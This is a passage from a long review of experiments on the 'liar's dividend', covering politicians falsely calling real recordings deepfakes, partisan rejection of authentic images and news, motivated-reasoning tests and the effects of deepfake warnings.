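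The results for belief are similar. Compared with the apology, the claim of misinformation lowered belief in the scandal by 0.33 standard deviations and the plain denial lowered it by 0.25. Both effects are large because an apology confirms the scandal. The 0.08 difference between them fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, and 0.09 lower after the plain denial. Denials did not lower trust when compared with silence, so the most likely explanation is that apologies raised it by confirming what the media had reported.

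Schiff and colleagues point out that even a precise finding of no difference would have two possible explanations. Liars may gain no more today than they did in the past, or public awareness of misinformation may now make every denial more believable, including a plain one, because listeners can think of the excuse for themselves. Study 3 cannot separate these explanations because all its participants were already used to hearing about "fake news". It also used only text, so it did not test whether calling a video a deepfake works better than plainly denying what the video shows. None of the other four studies included a plain denial.

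### A fact-check that removed the gain

In one part of Study 2, some participants read the politician's claim of informational uncertainty and then a short statement attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organization. The statement said there was evidence that the politician had made the remarks "as originally reported". According to the *Supporting Material*, the politician's claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. With the fact-check added, support was practically the same as when the politician said nothing (0.01 standard deviations lower).

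This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the gain that the fact-check removed was small and borderline significant. The test would have been more convincing in Study 4, where the same kind of denial raised support by 0.24. The fact-check also went unanswered, which seldom happens in real disputes, and few people had strong feelings about these retired politicians. People may not look for corrections either, since fewer than 2% of participants clicked on links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end of the survey.

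### Denials of video

The liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described depends on dismissing a recording, but only 3,467 of the 15,287 participants saw one, in Studies 1 and 4. In Study 1, calling the video a deepfake did not significantly increase support, whether the politician used informational uncertainty or oppositional rallying, and both strategies were significantly less effective against video than against text. In Study 4, informational uncertainty again did not significantly increase support, but oppositional rallying raised it by 0.14 standard deviations.

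Schiff and colleagues had predicted that false claims of fakery would help politicians less against video than against text, partly because of the *realism heuristic*. This is a mental shortcut by which people trust sound and moving pictures because they resemble direct experience. Watching a politician make a remark feels almost like being in the room, whereas people who read about it know they are relying on a reporter.

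The difference between text and video may also be partly due to the wording of the politician's replies. To dismiss a written story, the politician only had to say that it was false. Calling the video a deepfake implied that somebody had made the effort to fabricate it, which is a more demanding claim.

The researchers offer several explanations for the one positive result. Study 4 took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in Study 1 to 8% in Study 4. The two studies also recruited participants from different platforms.

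The result could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one of four. But the other three do not prove that there was no effect. The *Supporting Material* includes an analysis of Study 4 that leaves out the question about donating, which few people would do for any politician. In that analysis, the gain from denying a video was 0.15 for oppositional rallying and 0.06 for informational uncertainty. The margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so neither strategy was clearly better. With the two strategies combined, the gain was 0.11 for video, which is statistically significant, and 0.23 for text. Denying a video may therefore have worked about half as well in Study 4 as denying a written report.

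If video is hard to deny, politicians are less able to dismiss authentic footage, but the victim of a real deepfake may also find that a truthful denial is no more persuasive than a false one. Schiff and colleagues say that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

### A German experiment with two drunkenness scandals

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it was too early to conclude that denying video does not work. The only earlier tests they knew of were by Schiff and colleagues, and participants were already somewhat familiar with half of the videos. People tend to believe things they have encountered before, so this familiarity may have made the denials less effective.

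They also drew on the communication researcher Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, which holds that people accept what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. News about deepfakes might make viewers suspicious of a video, and they may then rely on the politician's word instead.

In an experiment in early 2024, 182 people in Germany watched one of two authentic videos of American state politicians, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both politicians slurred their words and paused while speaking. Participants imagined seeing the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake and appealed to informational uncertainty.

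Participants rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7 on five traits, such as competence and reliability. The average rating was about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology, with similar differences for the two politicians. The effect was roughly one standard deviation, about ten times as large as the advantage of claiming misinformation over apologizing in Study 3.

This does not mean that denying a video works ten times as well as denying a written report. The German study measured opinions of the politician's leadership, which may be easier to change than willingness to vote for or donate to somebody. The scandals also differed. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work has admitted to being unreliable, and reliability was one of the traits on the scale.

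The result is hard to interpret because no group saw the politician stay silent. If a silent politician would have scored 3.0, the deepfake claim raised the score by more than a point. If a silent politician would have scored 4.2, the claim did not help, and the whole difference came from the apology doing harm. Grohmann and colleagues chose an apology because they considered it the usual response to video evidence before deepfakes existed, and they recommend that future experiments include silence.

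They also asked participants to rate the video from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided". The deepfake claim raised this rating by 0.94 points on average, and each extra point was associated with a leadership rating about 0.22 points higher. Multiplying these figures gives an effect through suspicion of the video of about 0.20 points, out of a total difference of 1.22 points. The remaining five-sixths or so arose in other ways, such as through the apology's admission of guilt.

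Even the 0.20 figure is uncertain. The researchers could randomly assign the replies but not suspicion, and people who thought well of a politician may have been more willing to doubt the video. A single question is a crude measure of suspicion, though, and may have missed part of its effect.

The deepfake claim moved the average rating of Comey's video from 3.3 to 4.1, so viewers went from leaning towards "authentic" to being undecided. The average for Phelan's video was 4.1 when he apologized for what it showed and 5.2 when he claimed it was a deepfake, so viewers were undecided even after the apology. Either they suspected the video for reasons unrelated to his reply, or some of them took "technically manipulated" to include ordinary editing, although the researchers had given them a definition of deepfakes.

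Nearly two-thirds of the participants were students, and the average age was about 30. None could vote for either politician, which made their judgments more impartial but means the experiment cannot show how the politicians' own voters would have reacted. As in the American studies, the denial had no significant effect on trust in the media. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less, but they may have already distrusted it before the experiment.

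### When somebody else calls the video a deepfake

People other than the speaker can also dismiss a real recording as fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested false claims that an authentic speech by Frans Timmermans promoting the European Green Deal, a set of climate policies, was fake. The accusation appeared in an invented fact-check, not in a statement by Timmermans, and the speech involved no scandal. The experiment therefore tests whether an opponent can discredit a real video by imitating a trusted format.

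The researchers surveyed 788 Dutch adults twice, three days apart. One version of the fact-check said that the speech contained inaccurate claims, and the other said that it was a deepfake made by "the climate lobby". Some participants saw a fact-check straight after the video, others saw one only in the second survey, and a control group never saw one.

Both accusations made the video less credible. In a small pilot, its average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 when participants read that the speech was inaccurate and 3.78 when they read that it was a deepfake. In the main experiment, too, the deepfake accusation lowered the video's credibility no more than the accusation of inaccuracy did, although participants found the deepfake accusation itself less believable. The effect was still present three days later, and a fact-check shown three days after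 the video also lowered its credibility.

Hameleers and Marquart suggest that either accusation is enough to interrupt people's tendency to accept what they see. Their explanation also uses truth-default theory, but they think the accusation triggers suspicion of the video, whereas Grohmann and colleagues think people extended their default trust to the politician's denial. Both explanations fit the theory because it doesn't specify which of two conflicting messages people will trust. The realism heuristic makes a firmer prediction, that people should usually trust the video, but neither experiment gives it much support.

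The accusations did not change support for the Green Deal, perhaps because people's views on climate policy were already settled. In the first survey, they did more damage among people who considered climate change urgent, although the researchers had expected from motivated reasoning that they would work best on people who cared little about it. Those who considered it urgent may have had more trust to lose or cared more about getting the facts right. The difference was not statistically significant in the second survey, so the finding needs to be replicated.

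Like Study 3, this experiment found no clear advantage for the accusation that involved AI. The comparison is not exact, because the milder fact-check disputed only the accuracy of the words and left open whether Timmermans had said them.

### Showing that a message could be forged

A politician may do better by showing how the evidence could have been forged. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, by Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, tested this with text messages. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp let two people check that messages come from each other without leaving a signature that would prove it to anyone else. Cryptographers call this *deniability*, because the sender can later say that somebody made the message up. Reitinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would find that denial convincing.

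In two surveys from December 2021 and February 2022, they asked 1,200 Americans to imagine serving on a jury. The defendant was a fictional governor, Arden Fowler, and the evidence was a screenshot of a message in which he seemed to accept a bribe. They divided the 600 people in the first survey equally among six versions of the defence.

In the simplest version, the defence only said that the screenshot was fake. Of the people who read it, 66% thought that Fowler had definitely or probably taken the bribe, 29% were undecided and only 5% leaned towards innocence. Some readers (10%) wrote that the defence made them more inclined to believe the accusation. Participants were sceptical of the defence even though most knew that screenshots can be forged. Across both surveys, about 20% had faked one themselves and another 51% thought they could.

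Fewer participants thought Fowler had taken the bribe when they received evidence about forgery. In two versions, cryptographers from well-known universities testified that nothing proved who had written the message. In the other three, participants learned that Fowler's employer required him to use a messaging app in which anyone could easily alter a conversation. Some of these participants saw an example of a fake message, and others could edit a conversation themselves. In all five versions, no more than 29% thought he had taken the bribe, and the largest group considered guilt and innocence equally likely. The share who thought he had taken it was lowest, at 13%, among people who had tried the editor.

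In the second survey, trying the editor was more persuasive than hearing from the experts, but not significantly more persuasive than learning that the editor existed and seeing an example. So people needed a reason to think that this particular message would have been easy to forge, but that reason didn't have to come from making a forgery themselves.

These mock jurors reasoned roughly as the odds formula recommends. A bare claim of forgery gave them little reason to raise *f*, the chance of a forged message if Fowler was innocent, but a tool that anyone could use gave them good reason to raise it. The result also suggests that a denial needs more than general awareness of forgery to succeed. This counts against the simplest version of Chesney and Citron's prediction, in which an accused person benefits just because the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

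But jurors expect a defendant to produce evidence, so a bare denial may have looked worse in a courtroom than it would in a news story. No group heard the accusation without a denial, so it is impossible to tell from the 66% whether the denial helped or hurt. And because Fowler was fictional, there was no fact about whether he was lying, and the experiment measures only how well a denial persuades, whether it is true or false.

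The experiment also involved screenshots, which people have been able to fake for years. As an example of a fake, Reitinger and colleagues used an absurd message in which Fowler talks about a holiday on the moon. A politician accused on video could today show a deepfake of himself, made in a few minutes, saying something similarly absurd, but it is unknown whether that would work as well.

### Experiments older than today's video generators

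All the participants in these experiments answered by early 2024, most of them by the end of 2022, so they had not seen clips from generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. A participant in 2021 may have rejected a politician's claim that a video was a deepfake because she thought such a deepfake would be hard to make, which she would have less reason to think now.

The existing data provide little evidence of how much this matters. In the two American studies, the only significant gain from denying a video came in the later one, when more participants had heard of deepfakes, but the election and the change of platform could also explain it. In the *Supporting Material*, oppositional rallying worked better on members of the opposing party who were less familiar with deepfakes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if awareness made denials persuasive. This was an exploratory result in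 one subgroup, though, and it came from written scandals.

The scandals were also mild, and participants usually read the denial moments after learning of the accusation. Schiff and colleagues think this timing may exaggerate the benefit, because real denials often come later and compete with further reporting. They also think the benefit could be larger for politicians in office, whose allies and friendly media can repeat the claim.

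The odds formula also implies that denials should lose force as more guilty politicians use them. Grohmann and colleagues ask whether such claims at some point stop working and begin to hurt the person who makes them. None of these experiments could have detected such a point, because no participant heard the same politician make the claim about a second scandal.

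## Experiments on whether viewers call unwelcome images and videos fake

Viewers also reject real recordings even when no politician or fact-checker tells them to. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed Americans a mix of real and synthetic political videos. Partisans often mistook a real clip for a deepfake when it showed a leader of their own party in a scandal. Later experiments found similar patterns with still images and written news. The reason is harder to establish, because viewers may be protecting their side or may sincerely find the unwelcome material less plausible.

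### Republicans and Democrats judge the same clips

Barari and colleagues ran two experiments in autumn 2020 with the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. The first tested whether deepfakes deceive people more than other kinds of false news. Participants scrolled through a feed of real political stories, and some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. The deepfake video deceived 42% of those who saw it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. A fake audio clip deceived 44% and a written version 42%.

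In the second experiment, participants looked through a feed of eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Their party affected their judgments of authentic clips more than their judgments of deepfakes. The table shows how many people in each party correctly identified each of three authentic clips as real.

| Authentic clip | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president | 50% | 20% |
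| Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 | 81% | 58% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrong | 51% | 87% |

The figures for Tim Cook's name come from an early draft of the paper, which Nieman Lab quoted. The draft had slightly different figures for the other two clips (58% versus 22% for Obama, and 82% versus 60% for Trump on COVID-19), but the gaps were about the same.

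Two of these clips embarrassed a politician, and viewers from his own party were less willing to accept them as real. The COVID-19 clip made Trump look responsible, and his opponents were less willing to accept that one. Barari and colleagues interpret the results as partisan motivated reasoning.

Many people also doubted clips that suited them. Only half of Republicans accepted the Obama clip as real, although it damaged a Democrat. The researchers had asked everyone to look for deepfakes and had first told some participants whether they had seen one in the first experiment. This probably made people more suspicious than they would be at home. It matters less for the gap between the parties, because Republicans and Democrats received the same instructions.

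*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that, among 204 participants, Republicans rated the statements in deepfake videos as more believable than Democrats or independents did. But each person's rating was an average over all the clips, so the result doesn't show whether Republicans were more willing to believe the clips that suited them.

### Separating general from selective suspicion

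*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports a preregistered experiment with still images. The researchers took forty political images from social media, half authentic and half AI-generated, balanced between pro-Democrat and pro-Republican content. Each of the 1,800 participants judged a random selection.

Participants called 58.83% of the images AI-generated, although only 50% were. They correctly identified 81.81% of the synthetic images but mistook 35.86% of the authentic ones for AI-generated. They made this mistake more often when an authentic image conflicted with their party.

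*Signal detection theory* separates a viewer's discernment from her response bias. It assumes that every image arouses some suspicion, and that the viewer answers "AI" when her suspicion passes a threshold. Synthetic images arouse more suspicion on average, but some real images arouse more than some synthetic ones. Her discernment, *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for real images and the average for synthetic ones, in standard deviations. Her response bias, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is zero when the threshold is at the midpoint and negative when the threshold is lower, which makes her more likely to answer "AI".

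Let *H* be the share of synthetic images that people call AI, and *D* the share of authentic images that they call AI. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*D*) = 0.908 − (−0.362) = 1.27

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*D*)]/2 = −(0.908 − 0.362)/2 = −0.27

The formula for *c* is standard, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) also uses it in a study of AI labels on images. Both results are approximate because the calculation treats 1,800 people as a single viewer.

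The same formulas work for two experiments from the opening section, in which people judged photographs of damaged goods and silent clips of public speakers:

| Experiment | Synthetic items called AI | Authentic items called AI | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political images | 81.8% | 35.9% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| Consumer photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Clips of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |

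People dismissed authentic political images almost exactly as often as they dismissed authentic photographs of dented cars and spoiled food, but for different reasons. Tan and colleagues' participants dismissed real photographs because they could not tell them from synthetic ones. The viewers of political images were better at telling real from synthetic, and would have dismissed only about 26% of the authentic images if they had favoured neither answer. Their lean towards answering "AI" accounts for the other 10 percentage points of their dismissal rate.

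This lean toward calling images synthetic could be rational. A viewer with a *d′* of 1.27 who believes that 59% of the images are synthetic, and who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, should set her threshold at −0.27. The participants behaved as if they slightly overestimated the number of fakes, which is an easy mistake to make about political images on social media.

Very different kinds of viewer can also have the same average *c* of −0.27. The next table shows two invented viewers, both with a *d′* of 1.27. The first is equally suspicious of all images. The second is neutral toward welcome images and twice as suspicious of unwelcome ones as the first viewer is.

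| Viewer | Images | *c* | Authentic images dismissed | Synthetic images detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally suspicious | All | −0.27 | 36% | 82% |
| Selectively suspicious | Welcome | 0 | 26% | 74% |
| Selectively suspicious | Unwelcome | −0.54 | 46% | 88% |

If half the images are welcome and half unwelcome, the selective viewer dismisses 36% of authentic images overall and detects 81% of synthetic ones. Her totals are almost the same as the generally suspicious viewer's, so researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing their judgments of welcome and unwelcome images. The participants in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* showed some of both kinds of suspicion, since they leaned towards "AI" on average and made more mistakes about authentic images that conflicted with their party.

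The selective viewer also detects more unwelcome synthetic images than welcome ones, so an experiment that showed only unwelcome deepfakes would make her seem good at spotting fakes.

Even her double standard could come from an honest belief about who posts more fakes. A viewer would choose these two thresholds if she expected half of welcome images and two-thirds of unwelcome ones to be synthetic.

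A bias toward answering "fake" leads people to reject more real images when real and synthetic ones are harder to tell apart. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) put 120 deliberately difficult images on a website, where 165 people judged them twenty at a time. The synthetic images came from Midjourney. Average accuracy was 54%, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.2 for people with no bias either way. Viewers with that *d′* and the same *c* of −0.27 would dismiss 57% of authentic images. As generators improve, people may therefore reject more real images even if they become no more suspicious.

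*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* also found that people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better at judging both authentic and synthetic images. Knowledge of generative AI mainly helped people detect synthetic images and did little to stop them from wrongly rejecting authentic ones. By the formulas, a rise in *H* with no change in *D* increases discernment but also moves *c* further towards "AI".

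### The same pattern in written news

Researchers have studied partisan suspicion of written news much more thoroughly than suspicion of images and videos. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Most of these experiments did not involve AI, but judging whether news is accurate is similar to judging whether an image or video is real.

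In 31 of the samples, researchers compared news that suited participants' politics with news that conflicted with it. Pfänder and Altay measured scepticism by how much worse people were at accepting true news than at rejecting false news. This difference was 0.58 standard deviations for news that conflicted with participants' politics and −0.20 for news that suited it, the latter not significantly different from zero. Discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, differed by only 0.08 between the two kinds of news, which was also not significant.

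People therefore behaved much like the selectively suspicious viewer in the table. They were about as good at telling true from false whichever side the news favoured, but they needed more convincing before they believed news they disliked. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports nearly the same result for politicians' statements. Agreement with a participant's ideology had an effect of about 0.66 on whether she believed a statement and about 0.08 on how well she told true statements from false ones.

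The tendency does not seem to be limited to the United States. Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in overall scepticism between US samples and samples from elsewhere, although only about 8% of participants came from Africa and Asia combined. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* cites studies from Scotland and Turkey in which people also tended to regard politically unwelcome news as fake.

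Studies that showed news headlines with a picture found more scepticism than studies that showed the headline alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. The realism heuristic would suggest the opposite, that pictures make news more convincing. However, this compares different studies, so something other than the pictures may have caused the difference.

### When an AI verdict appears beside the story

Awareness of AI might make people more selective about what they suspect. Manghi tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, a laboratory study in Rome in which 76 participants judged 30 short written news items as true or false. People wrote the false items in the first ten, and ChatGPT wrote those in the second ten, though participants did not know this. For the last ten, the screen showed an AI system's estimate of the probability that each item was true.

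Before the task, participants stated their views on foreign policy, immigration, economic policy and LGBT rights. From these, Manghi calculated how strongly each person's views pushed them towards a wrong answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. For someone who wants immigration to be as restricted as possible, a true story that supports the case for restriction scores −1, because their views push them towards the right answer, while a true story that undermines it scores 1.

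In the first part, each extra point on this scale raised the chance of a mistake by 6.3 percentage points. The person in the example would be about 13 points more likely to misjudge the unwelcome true story than the welcome one. In the last part, each extra point raised the chance of a mistake by 15.2 percentage points, 8.9 more than in the first part, which widens the difference between the two stories to about 30 points. The increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022), and it remained when Manghi adjusted for the items' topics and order.

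Participants also rejected more true stories once the AI verdicts appeared, with the share rising to 18% from about 14% in the first part and 12% in the second. The increase from the second part was borderline significant (*p* = 0.055), and the increase from the first was not significant. Overall accuracy stayed close to 80%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the steeper slope. All participants completed the three parts in the same order, and each part used different news items, so the AI verdicts were not the only thing that changed. The slope had already fallen to about 1 point in the second part, even though the participants' screens and instructions hadn't changed. That fall was not significant, but it suggests that the slope can vary considerably between sets of stories. The AI system also estimated whether a story was true, regardless of who had written it. The experiment therefore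 tested the effect of making AI visible while people judge the news, and it doesn't show that people used AI as an excuse to reject what they disliked.

Manghi also found that participants tended to disregard the AI's verdict when it was close to 50%, whichever side the verdict favoured. Someone protecting their beliefs would be expected to disregard such a hesitant verdict only when it contradicted those beliefs. Manghi warns that the results cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from other explanations, since people may also pay less attention to stories that seem obviously right, or interpret ambiguous details in light of what they already believe.

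### What viewers expected and what they had already seen

By the odds formula, a small difference in prior beliefs can produce the gaps that Barari and colleagues found. For the Obama clip, the odds were 1 among Republicans and 1/4 among Democrats. If Republicans' prior odds that Obama would offer Russia a private deal were four times those of Democrats, the two parties could have given the clip equal weight and still reached these different odds.

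People judge clips partly by whether the words fit the speaker. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants who only read what a politician supposedly said identified 57% to 58% of the items correctly, slightly better than guessing. With full video and sound, they identified 74% correctly in one experiment and 82% in another, so the words were only one of several clues. A Democrat who had heard Trump play down COVID-19 for months had some reason to doubt a clip of him urging caution, even if she did not want to think badly of him.

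Expectations also seem to have affected which of Barari and colleagues' deepfakes people caught. They most often caught the one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election (89%) and least often the one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan (21%). Washington University in St. Louis quotes Lucas as saying that the more controversial the event in a deepfake, the less credible it is. The same habit would lead viewers to reject authentic footage of a surprising scandal, whichever party it hurt.

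Viewers may also have seen some of the authentic clips before. Barari and colleagues argued that this makes the party gaps more striking. Both left- and right-leaning outlets had covered the real events, so people on both sides should have recognized them.

But the gap could arise if one side had seen a clip more often than the other. Republicans may have seen the Obama clip many times in attacks on him, and Democrats may have seen Trump get Tim Cook's name wrong on several comedy programmes. People who remember a clip from the news have a strong reason to call it authentic, regardless of their motives or their general opinion of the politician.

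Uneven familiarity would also explain why party made so little difference to judgments of the deepfakes, since no news programme had covered the events they showed. Motivated reasoning explains this result less well. A partisan who needs less evidence to call unwelcome clips fake should catch more of the deepfakes that embarrass her own side, like the selectively suspicious viewer in the table, and different prior beliefs should produce a similar gap. But the deepfakes may have been a poor test. When 89% of people reject a clip, there is little room for the parties to differ, and few people have strong feelings about a remark on tax. Nieman Lab also noticed amateurish details in some of the false news banners, such as the wrong typeface, which people could have spotted whatever their politics.

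Some participants may have understood the question differently. Nieman Lab suggests that committed partisans also considered whether a clip gave a fair picture of reality. A Democrat might know that Trump really did urge caution about COVID-19 and still feel that the clip misrepresented his record, and a Trump supporter might feel the same about a slip of the tongue that his critics had made into a story. If so, some participants who answered "fake" meant "misleading". Schiff and colleagues' first question about belief was similarly ambiguous.

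### Thaler's test for motivated reasoning

To show that motives matter, an experiment has to give people information they would treat neutrally if they were only trying to be right. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) found a way to do this for any factual question with a numerical answer. The experiment, run in June 2018, involved no images or AI, but participants had to decide whether a message came from a truthful or a false source.

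In one question, participants read that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Obama became president, and estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. They gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. Suppose a Republican answers 60. She then receives a message saying either that the true answer is greater than 60 or that it is less than 60. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She doesn't know which, and has to estimate the probability that it came from True News.

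If she reasons only about probabilities, she should give the same estimate whichever message she receives, because neither message is evidence about its source. By her own account, the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so True News would send "greater" half the time. Fake News would also send it half the time, whenever the answer is lower. But if she wants to believe that crime rose under Obama, she will prefer the "greater" message and may trust it more.

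Thaler's model adds one term to the odds formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × *L* × *e*^(φ*m*)

The odds are those of True News against Fake News, and *L* is the strength of the evidence. *m* is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how far she lets this influence her. If φ is zero, the last term equals 1 and the formula is the ordinary one. Thaler compares the answer with each person's own median, which makes *L* equal to 1, so a systematic difference between welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term.

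The design removes the difference in prior beliefs as well as the effects of misjudging evidence. People who underreact to evidence, or who hold too strongly to their existing views of the sources, would also rate the two messages equally, because neither message contains evidence.

After excluding people who failed attention checks or liked both parties equally, Thaler had 897 participants. Across nine political topics, they thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one favouring the other party (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was larger among stronger partisans, and it was significant for eight of the nine topics taken separately. A replication a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

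Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages about these questions less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones, so they seem to have trusted news they liked too much and news they disliked too little.

As a result, participants trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News on political topics. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their party, so a message that pushed them further that way was welcome but usually false, and a correction was usually unwelcome.

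The design depends on people reporting their median honestly. If the Republican believes the rate was 70 but answers 60 to seem moderate, she would expect a truthful source to tell her "greater than 60", so she is right to trust that message more. Participants earned points for accurate guesses, which gave them a reason to report their real median, and Thaler's checks suggest that misreporting does not explain the results.

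Thaler's experiment is the best evidence that motivated reasoning affects decisions about what is fake, but the effect is modest. If average trust was 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones, the motive multiplied the odds of trusting a message by about 1.4. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, the two parties' odds of accepting the Obama clip differed by a factor of 4. If the parties had differed only by a motive of the size Thaler found, roughly 41% of Democrats would have accepted the clip, compared with the 20% who did. People may feel more strongly about a president they admire than about crime statistics, but prior beliefs and familiarity could also explain much of the gap.

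### Teams with the same knowledge

Republicans and Democrats have spent years reading different news, so any comparison between them may reflect differences in what they know. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by creating partisans in the laboratory, in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults.

Participants took a sham personality test that appeared to match them with a team, but the researchers assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. One statement, flattering to Spain, was that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because assignment was random, members of Team Spain knew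 no more about Spain, on average, than members of Team Greece.

Participants accepted statements that favoured their own team more readily than statements that favoured the other team. Hubeny and colleagues used signal detection theory to show that participants had a lower threshold, measured by *c*, for accepting the favourable statements. A participant's team was not evidence about Nobel Prizes, so it should not have changed her answer.

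An earlier study by Gawronski, Ng and Luke pointed to a different cause. According to PsyPost, differences in how readily people accept congenial and uncongenial news seemed to arise from overconfidence and a failure to recognize the limits of one's knowledge. A Democrat who overestimates how much she knows about Obama might reject the real clip because she is sure she would have heard of it. Overconfidence cannot easily explain the results for Spain and Greece, unless joining a team made people feel they knew more about its country.

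Together, the experiments by Thaler and by Hubeny and colleagues show that wanting something to be true can change people's judgment even when what they know gives them no reason to lean either way. None of these experiments used pictures or recordings. Wishes might affect judgments of video less, because a video contains more evidence than a single sentence, but the best synthetic videos now leave viewers nearly as uncertain as a sentence about Nobel Prizes would.

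### Answers that cheer for one's side

Survey respondents may not mean what they say. A Democrat may recognize the Obama clip as real but call it fake to support him. Researchers call this *expressive responding*. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), a paper on political bias in AI models, quotes a description of such answers as "insincere" and given "to send a partisan message". In an experiment on authenticity, they would look exactly like sincere judgments that the clip is fake.

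Barari and colleagues' results contain one piece of evidence against this explanation. Somebody who is cheering should call a damaging deepfake real if it shows an opponent and fake if it shows an ally. Cheering would therefore have split the parties over both the deepfakes and the authentic clips, but the split over the deepfakes was much smaller.

Paying people for correct answers discourages them from giving answers they don't believe just to support their political side. Manghi chose one of the ten answers in each part at random and paid €5 if it was right, so participants gave up an average of 50 cents for each answer they knowingly got wrong. The participants' politics still predicted their mistakes, which suggests that many of those mistakes were sincere.

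Thaler also rewarded accuracy, but small exaggerations barely lowered a participant's expected score. Participants gave their estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who believed that a message had a 50% chance of being true could expect 75 points for answering 50% and 74 for answering 60%. The average gap between welcome and unwelcome messages was about one step, so participants could have produced part of it by slightly shading their answers toward what they wanted to be true. Members of Team Spain may likewise have marked flattering statements as true because they were playing along.

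For some purposes, it hardly matters whether viewers who call a real video fake believe what they say. People who comment on videos online are not paid for being right, and someone who writes "this is AI" out of loyalty leaves the same comment as someone who believes it.

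## Experiments on warnings and AI literacy

Chesney and Citron predicted that the liar's dividend would grow as the public learned about deepfakes. That should happen if education increases people's doubt faster than their skill at telling real from fake. Researchers have measured both by warning or teaching people and then showing them authentic and synthetic items. General warnings have made people more suspicious of authentic items as well as fakes, but no better at telling them apart. Lessons about the flaws in AI-generated images have improved this skill, but people who took them often rejected more real images too.

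### Warnings above political videos

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports the most direct test, two online experiments with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording, and the rest saw a deepfake of the same speech, which the researchers made by laying a computer-generated version of the actor's face over his own.

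Half of each group saw a warning above the video. It said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that a computer could now "convincingly manipulate videos of people". It did not mention the video below it.

Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points (0.3 standard deviations) for the deepfake and by 0.73 points (0.5 standard deviations) for the real recording. If the warning had helped people spot fakes, the rating should have risen more for the deepfake. It rose more for the real recording, though the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

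The second experiment used authentic footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew his party. A warning raised the share who agreed that the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%, and the average rating by 0.26 points. At the end of the survey, participants who had read the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

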